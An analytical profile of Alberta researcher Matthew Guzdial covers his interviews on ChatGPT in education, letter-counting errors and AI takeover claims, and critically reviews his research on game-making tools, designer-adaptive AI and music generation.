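In the two interviews, he talked mostly about students. He gave the first interview four months after ChatGPT came out. Asked whether using AI is always plagiarism, he said it depends on how a student uses it. A student who pastes in a large amount of ChatGPT's text might be plagiarising ChatGPT by passing off its words as their own. He was less sure whether ChatGPT was plagiarising the people whose writing its developers had scraped from the internet. It usually doesn't quote them exactly, although a user can make it do so.

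He thought image generators such as Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, which use a different method called diffusion, were much more likely to copy their training data. He also warned that their output might not be copyrightable, and that using them could in some cases expose a person to a lawsuit.

In March, Guzdial was fairly optimistic about catching students who cheat. ChatGPT is built on a transformer, a kind of network that learns which words in its input to give the most weight. If two prompts share those words, the answers will be similar. Guzdial concluded from this that one could judge whether a text had probably come from such a model. He added that people with experience of machine-written text could spot it "pretty easily", but that a professor of English literature might lack that experience, and that professors had neither the time nor the interest for training in it.

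By September he was criticising the people who sold detectors, telling The Gateway that they were exploiting professors' fear of plagiarism and that their tools gave many "false positives", in which the detector flags honest work. That is compatible with what he had said in March. Machine-written text may have typical features, but people sometimes write that way too, so a detector that looks for those features will wrongly flag some of their work. He also said that small edits can change a detector's result, which suggests that a student who cheats can escape detection by making a few changes.

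His own answer was to set better assignments. He thought asking for "a five-page essay on blank" was a terrible way to teach, and that a good assignment shouldn't be "cheatable or hackable". In March he had said that some professors at other universities had replaced essays with short answers that referred to things said in a lecture, which ChatGPT had no access to. He said some in his own department encouraged students to use GitHub's AI coding assistant, because code has to compile, so a bad answer is obvious at once.

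Both changes are less secure than they sound. A student can give a chatbot the lecture's content by pasting in the notes. Compiling is also a weak check, because a program that follows the rules of its language can still do the wrong thing.

Guzdial didn't object to all uses of AI in education. He mentioned research on automated teaching assistants and on choosing the order of problems that would best help a student learn, and he said that some computing classes expected students to use AI. But he advised students who cared about their education against using ChatGPT to teach themselves. He said in March 2023 that the sources it gave were "going to be fictional much of the time", a comment about ChatGPT at that time, not current models. His worry that students would use AI to avoid learning would apply even more to a model that was always right.

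### Why models miscount letters

TechCrunch interviewed Guzdial in August 2024 for an article on why AI couldn't spell "strawberry". Yank-Jacobs (2026) recalls in *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count* that most models of that generation got letter counts wrong about half the time.

Guzdial explained that a language model works on numbers rather than reading text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into numbers. The word "the" reaches the model as a single code for the whole word, so the model, in his words, "does not know about 'T' 'H' 'E.'"

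His quotation circulated again in May 2026, after people noticed that Google's AI Overview, the AI-written answer at the top of its search results, counted two Ps in the word "Google". PC Gamer's *'There are two 'P's in the word Google'* reprinted it without mentioning that it was nearly two years old. Google told TechCrunch that counting letters within words was a known challenge and that it was working on a fix.

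When the reporter in the same article asked how many Rs there are in "enigmatic", AI Overview answered one, then spelled the word correctly, letter by letter, with no R. It could do this because models can learn spellings from their training text, even though the encoding of a prompt doesn't give them its individual letters. The encoding therefore makes counting letters harder, since the model has to recall the spelling first, but not impossible. In this case the answer came before the spelling, which may be why it was wrong.

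The mistake is also a poor guide to what AI could do by then. It came from one search feature, and Yank-Jacobs notes that language models had improved rapidly at scientific reasoning and coding since the "strawberry" days.

### Takeover, misuse and regulation

Guzdial discussed catastrophic risk in his September 2023 interview with The Gateway. Many people were claiming that AI would reach human-level intelligence within two, three or five years and then take over. He called this "absolute garbage nonsense" and said there was no evidence that AI would reach that level. He said he was not worried about AI "becoming sapient or sentient and destroying all humans".

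These claims can be judged separately. Someone can doubt that human-level AI will arrive within five years and still expect it eventually, or expect it soon and think that people will keep control of it. The remark about sentience misses much of the worry about takeover, which is usually about what a system could do and what goals it would pursue, and these could make it dangerous even if it weren't conscious.

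The longest forecast he rejected runs until September 2028. His claim that there was no evidence for human-level AI is much harder to defend now, given how far AI has come since 2023.

He did worry, however, about people misusing AI and the fear of it, and said this would certainly be a big problem "if we leave it alone". He thought some people made the opposite mistake to the doomsayers, playing down the risks because they underestimated the technology. He saw mostly positive potential in AI, but said "we won't get there for free". He had also quizzed students about AI in *Fact or Cap*, a video series for the university's Instagram account. He said the public needed to understand the real risks amid what he called "apocalyptic nonsense".

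Guzdial gives no view in either Gateway interview on how governments should regulate AI or on research into making AI systems safe, so the interviews are not evidence that he supports or opposes either. The second article does include a call to regulate how AI companies use data, but it came from Tugba Yoldas, a doctoral candidate in philosophy.

The news feed on the GRAIL Lab site has more recent items on related subjects. In January 2026 it linked to a Financial Post article headlined *Artificial intelligence blame for video-game industry layoffs may be misguided*. It also links to CBC items from the same year on technology jobs (April), AI wearables (October), an executive's claim that the "singularity has begun" (October), and whether AI-written code could be behind recent outages (November). The singularity is a supposed point at which AI improves so fast that people can no longer predict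 or control what follows. The feed carries only headlines and dates, with no remarks from Guzdial, so it doesn't show whether he has changed his mind since 2023.

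## Research at Alberta, 2019 to 2026: tools for designers and learning from little data

Guzdial used to run a club for gamers, where he met dozens of young people who had elaborate ideas for games but no way to make them. In Science News Explores' *AI, make me a video game*, he calls it "heartbreaking" for them to realise this, and says he wants to "empower people to be able to make games on their own". He would also like people to make small games to explain things to one another.

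Someone with an idea for a new game can give a program only a handful of examples of it. Much of the research at Alberta has dealt with how tools can learn from so little data.

### Mechanic Maker

Vardan Saini and Guzdial demonstrated a tool called Mechanic Maker in 2020. Sumner, Saini and Guzdial (2024) describe a fuller version and a test of it in *Mechanic Maker*. The user makes a game by showing what should happen, without writing code. To make a character walk right when the player presses a key, the user puts the character on a grid, marks the key as pressed, and places the character one square further right in the next frame. The program finds rules that turn each frame into the next. When the user opens another frame, faint images show what the current rules predict, and the user can accept or correct the prediction. The user can switch to a play mode at any point to run the rules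 as a game.

The program that finds the rules is a modified version of the 2017 engine learner. It still learns by dropping needless conditions from over-specific rules. Because a user won't wait two weeks for a result, it now builds on the last set of rules each time a frame arrives, and stops after ten attempts and keeps the best set found so far. Unlike the 2017 program, it also has facts for which keys are down.

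One rule it learned makes the bird jump in a copy of *Flappy Bird*. The rule changes the bird's vertical speed from −1 to +1, so that a falling bird rises. It applies only if all of these are true:

- the space bar is down, and none of the arrow keys is down or was down in the previous frame
- the bird is falling at a speed of 1 and not moving sideways
- the pipe is moving left at a speed of 1 and not moving up or down
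- the bird and the pipe have their usual images

A programmer would have made the jump depend on little more than the space bar. The conditions about the pipe are left over from the user's examples, much like the cloud in the Mario example. If the user later made the pipe stop, the bird could no longer jump until another example removed those conditions.

Sixteen people tried the tool for an hour each. They followed a tutorial on *Sokoban*, a game about pushing crates, then had fifteen minutes to copy a simplified *Flappy Bird* from a video of the finished game and fifteen more to make whatever they liked. For *Sokoban* and *Flappy Bird*, the researchers measured how well each person's rules predicted the frames of a reference version. Most people's rules did better than assuming nothing changes. The correlation between programming experience and error was 0.11 for *Sokoban* and 0.21 for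 *Flappy Bird*, neither significant. Sumner and colleagues conclude that the tool works equally well for programmers and non-programmers.

That needs a larger study, because with sixteen people, those correlations are compatible with experience helping a fair amount, or even hurting. Only two of the seven "non-programmers" had never written any code. The study does support the claim that people with little experience can make some progress with the tool in an hour. Participants mostly enjoyed it and thought it had value, but they were less positive about whether it gave them the results they wanted. It worked best with few frames and few objects, which is a serious limit for anyone with an elaborate design in mind.

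*Mechanic Maker 2.0* (2023), by Johor Jara Gonzalez, Seth Cooper and Guzdial, describes a program that generates new game rules and uses reinforcement learning to evaluate them. It inspects a game's code for variables that a new rule could change. The name is misleading, since the program doesn't learn from a user's examples, and Sumner and colleagues class it with programs that invent rules on their own.

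### When should an AI partner adapt?

Morai Maker's AI had updated itself after every piece of feedback. Emily Halina, who held an undergraduate research award, worked with Guzdial on whether it would be better to wait for more input before updating. It's hard to tell a composer's style from a few notes of a tune, so a model that retrains on them may learn the wrong thing.

Halina and Guzdial (2022), in *Threshold Designer Adaptation*, tested this with KiaiTime, an editor for the drumming game *Taiko no Tatsujin*. The designer makes a chart, the sequence of notes that a player has to hit in time to a song, and can hand any stretch of it to the AI to fill in. The AI was an LSTM that had already trained on 100 charts by many designers. It collects the designer's own work as samples of 23 milliseconds each and retrains when

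$$M \ge \delta(k+1)$$

where $M$ is the number of samples so far, $k$ is the number of times it has already retrained, and $\delta$ is the threshold. To choose $\delta$, the researchers took finished charts by three designers, retrained the model on the start of each chart and checked how well it completed the rest. Of the four values they tried, 1,024 samples worked best for all three. That is about a fifth of a two-minute chart.

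Twenty designers, half of them experts, then each made one chart with this AI and one with an AI that retrained on every new sample. They kept 72.5% of the notes from the AI that waited, compared with 59.6% from the other (p < 0.03). Their charts also used 21.7% of the possible rhythmic patterns, compared with 18.8%, which the researchers took as a sign of quality because good charts tend to be more varied. That difference was only just significant in a one-sided test.

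Eleven designers got more enjoyment from working with the AI that waited, and six from working with the other. Halina and Guzdial report this difference as significant, but they used a test meant for two separate groups, and here the same people judged both AIs. If designers had no real preference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about a third of the time. There was no significant difference in which AI the designers thought had learned better, made better contributions or frustrated them more.

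The notes designers kept are therefore the best evidence that waiting helps. Every AI in the study adapted, so the study can't show that adapting was better than leaving the model unchanged. In the researchers' simulations, though, retraining at the threshold improved on the original model.

### Iranian folk music

A single designer's chart provides little data, but it resembles the charts the model was trained on. With Anahita Doosti, Guzdial studied a harder case, in which the new material is of a different kind from the training data. MusicVAE, a music model from Google's Magenta project, had been trained on about 1.5 million music files from the web. Google has not published the list, but most such files are fans' transcriptions of popular songs.

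In *Transfer learning for Underrepresented Music Generation*, Doosti and Guzdial (2023) first gave the model ten songs from each of four genres and measured what share of the notes it could reproduce. The share was 95.8% for synth pop, 87.9% for horror film scores, 84.4% for Nintendo game music and only 43.8% for Iranian folk music.

They then collected 100 Iranian folk pieces and tried to adapt the model with conceptual expansion, which makes weighted combinations of the patterns the model learned from pop songs. These combinations may come close to Iranian patterns the model never learned. They searched for good combinations with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of options and explores the promising branches further. The root of the tree is the original model, and each branch is a different set of combinations. The search kept the three models that best reproduced the training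 pieces.

They divided the pieces into training and test sets in five different ways, with 80 pieces to train on and 20 to test on each time. These are the percentages of test notes that the most successful methods reproduced:

| | Split 1 | Split 2 | Split 3 | Split 4 | Split 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90.62 | 87.50 | 75.00 | 37.50 | 90.62 | 76.24 |
| Last layer retrained | 96.87 | 96.87 | 65.62 | 40.62 | 93.75 | 78.75 |
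| Conceptual expansion | 93.75 | 97.90 | 83.34 | 51.07 | 93.77 | 83.97 |

Retraining every layer did worse than leaving the model unchanged (55.00%), probably because the model lost useful patterns. Training from scratch did worst (34.27%).

Conceptual expansion has the best average, but nearly all of its lead over the usual method, retraining the last layer, comes from splits 3 and 4. The two methods are about level on the other three. The original model also did far better on these pieces than on the first ten, so Iranian folk music may be less foreign to it than it appeared from the 43.8%.

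The scores are also odd. In split 1, the original model got 93.75% on the 80 training pieces. Those pieces should be the test pieces of the other four splits, but it scored no higher than 90.62% on any of those four test sets. An average can't be higher than all of its parts, so the researchers probably scored only a sample from each set, which makes small differences even less reliable.

Reproducing a tune is also easier than writing one. Doosti, who knows Iranian music well, thought that melodies from both adapted models sounded more like Iranian folk music than the original model's did, with a narrower range and more repeated notes. The researchers call this judgement highly subjective and say a proper test would need a panel of experts. Guzdial later wrote that the method had outperformed others in making a model for generating Iranian folk music, but the measured advantage was in reproducing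 tunes.

### Rules from a single video

The group also returned to learning games from video. The two-page paper *Learning Finite State Machines with Gameplay Video* (Goel and Guzdial, 2025) reports a playable model of *Pac-Man* that behaves like the original in most cases. A finite state machine is a set of states, such as "chasing" and "fleeing", with rules for moving between them. Dave Goel, Guzdial and Anurag Sarkar gave a fuller account of what appears to be the same project at a conference in Copenhagen in August 2026.

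*Finite Automata Extraction* (Goel, Guzdial and Sarkar, 2025) describes a system that removes one of the main chores of the 2017 method, supplying the sprites. A neural network learns them from the video and turns each frame into a grid. A person then marks which kinds of sprite need a program. For each marked kind, the system starts with an empty program and adds or removes IF-THEN statements, keeping the change that best predicts the next frames. The statements are written in a small language called Retro Coder, with conditions such as "this sprite is next to Pac-Man" and actions such as "move towards Pac-Man" or "turn into another sprite".

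The test game was a simplified *Pac-Man* with one ghost on an eight-by-eight map. From one video, the system learned the exact rule for pellets, which vanish when Pac-Man reaches them. It also learned that the ghost chases Pac-Man and becomes vulnerable when he eats a pellet, though it added a spurious rule to these two. When Pac-Man eats the ghost, its eyes should return to the centre of the map, but in the learned program they disappear.

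Building rules up from nothing makes them much shorter. In the 2025 version of the paper, the code for *River Raid*, a shooting game, averaged two conditions, against about 125 for the 2017 program trained on the same video. Whether the new rules also predict the game better is less clear. In the *Pac-Man* test where each system had to continue from a single starting frame, the 2017 program showed the same picture over and over, and its images still scored closer to the real ones than the new system's did. The new system went astray as soon as the eyes or a vulnerable ghost appeared. (GameGAN, a neural network from Nvidia, learned nothing useful from so little video, as one would expect.)

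The researchers care more about what a developer can do with the code. They made two variations with small edits: they replaced one rule to make the pellets chase Pac-Man, and added one to the boats in *River Raid* so that the player could destroy the boats by touching fuel. They assumed that a developer would have corrected the mistakes in the learned code first, and they don't think either variation is a better game than the original.

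### Genie and its successors

Google DeepMind's Genie, by contrast, has no human-readable rules and generates each new frame by predicting what should come next. MIT Technology Review covered it in February 2024 under the headline "Google DeepMind's new generative model makes Super Mario–like games from scratch", as reproduced in the GRAIL Lab's news feed, a description that would also roughly fit Guzdial's own work in 2018.

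Cartoon Brew reported that earlier models had needed a record of the player's button presses, while Genie learned eight character actions from video alone. Guzdial's 2017 program hadn't needed button presses either, though it relied on much more hand-written knowledge. Genie's developers shared his aim, hoping that many people, including children, could one day use it to make their own game-like worlds.

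Later versions are much more capable. Google DeepMind (2024) presented Genie 2 mainly as a way to generate varied worlds for training AI agents, and also as a prototyping tool for designers. Its 3D worlds lasted up to a minute. The newest version, Genie 4, was announced in October 2026. According to Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*, people can create photorealistic worlds from text or images, then explore and change them in real time. Genie 4 also generates sound, according to Gangwar (2026) in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, and only selected testers can use it so far.

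Guzdial told Science News Explores about the weakness of this approach when discussing Oasis, a neural imitation of *Minecraft* that two other companies released in 2024. If you walk up to a wall and then back away, he said, "you're in a completely different space". Oasis has no map, so when a wall fills the view, the model has nothing to restore the room from. Genie 4 has improved on this, but Google acknowledges that objects and details can still drift over time (Popular AI, 2026, *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through*).

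Explicit rules stay the same during play, so pellets that vanish when Pac-Man touches them will still do so an hour later. A developer who wants something else can find the rule and change it. Goel and colleagues add that few developers could afford to train a large neural model, so most would depend on a company that might withdraw its model, as OpenAI did with its video generator Sora. Their own system learned *River Raid* in under fourteen minutes.

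A neural simulator can show things that nobody has defined in a language. Genie 4, for example, can make a castle in a storm from a sentence. Retro Coder can't express a timer, a random event, a new enemy arriving from off screen or a rotating sprite unless someone extends its language. Genie 4's castle is far better than an eight-by-eight maze for someone who wants to walk around an imagined place, but a small set of dependable rules may be more useful to someone who wants a game with a score and a way to lose.

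### Generative AI as procedural generation

In *Human-AI Interaction Generation*, a 2024 conference paper, Guzdial argues that generative AI and procedural content generation (PCG) are the same process at the highest level. He writes both as $Y = G(X)$, where $X$ is the set of possible inputs, $G$ the set of possible generators and $Y$ the set of possible outputs. A prompt to ChatGPT and the random noise that starts a level generator are both inputs. Even a generator that people call autonomous needs someone to start it, so he rejects the usual division between programs that work alone and programs that work with a person.

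The equation is too general to be very useful, since it would also describe a pocket calculator. More usefully, he names three attributes that he thinks are less common in generative AI tools than in PCG research.

**Human-centered input alignment** is how well the inputs a generator accepts match what its users expect to give it. Developers of generative AI try to accept every kind of input, which Guzdial thinks is often a mistake. SketchBetween, which he made with Loftsdottir, takes two coloured frames and rough sketches of the frames between them, which an animator would already have. It coloured the sketches better than general-purpose methods did.

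His example of failure is Anhinga, a puzzle editor that generated new variations after every change the designer made. Designers found it easy to use but significantly preferred a version without the generator. They also believed the puzzles they made without the generator were harder, though the evidence suggested the opposite. Guzdial blames the constant feedback for overloading them.

**Adaptability** is how far a generator adjusts to its user over a series of exchanges. Guzdial cites Morai Maker and KiaiTime. He writes that Morai Maker's users could identify the adaptation and preferred it, but this claim is stronger than the study supports. He also cites a study in which adaptation did no better than random behaviour. He writes that generative AI tools seldom adapt because of the cost of retraining. That cost matters less than it did, since a chatbot can follow a user's earlier corrections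 without retraining.

**Novelty** is the ability to produce things outside what a generator learned or what its makers wrote into it. Guzdial relies on conceptual expansion for this, including in his work on generated games and Iranian music. Novelty is the hardest of the three to get from more data, because a new kind of game has no existing examples to collect.

In 2022, Guzdial, Sam Snodgrass and Adam Summerville wrote a textbook on procedural content generation through machine learning. His group still works on game levels as well as rules. AIIDE's *Accepted Papers* (2026) lists a full paper by Ross Mawhorter and Guzdial on dividing game levels into segments and generating new levels as collages.

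### Chatbots that write games

People who can't program can now also ask a chatbot for the code. In early 2025, John Hester, a retired software developer in California, asked the chatbot Grok 3 for a version of *Pac-Man*. He told Science News Explores that the first attempt had a square Pac-Man, a tiny maze and no dots. After about two hours of asking for changes, he had a working game without writing any of the code himself. Coding models have improved a great deal since then.

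Chatbots that write code are a bigger challenge to Guzdial's tools than Genie is. Their code is as explicit as a learned rule, and a developer can edit it. It can include timers and random events, and producing it requires no video or demonstration. Most of Goel and colleagues' objections to neural simulators don't apply to this code, though the user still depends on a company for the chatbot.

Mechanic Maker may still have an advantage when a change is easier to show than to describe. A beginner may not know how to explain what is wrong with a jump, but can drag the character to where it should have landed. The tool also learns only from its user's examples, which matters to artists who object that generative models copy their work without permission. Hester's success is limited evidence about beginners, because Hester, as a former developer, knows what to ask for and how to describe a fault.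 The Mechanic Maker study did not compare the tool with a chatbot or a visual programming tool such as Scratch, so it is still unknown whether beginners would get closer to the game they had in mind by demonstrating or describing it.
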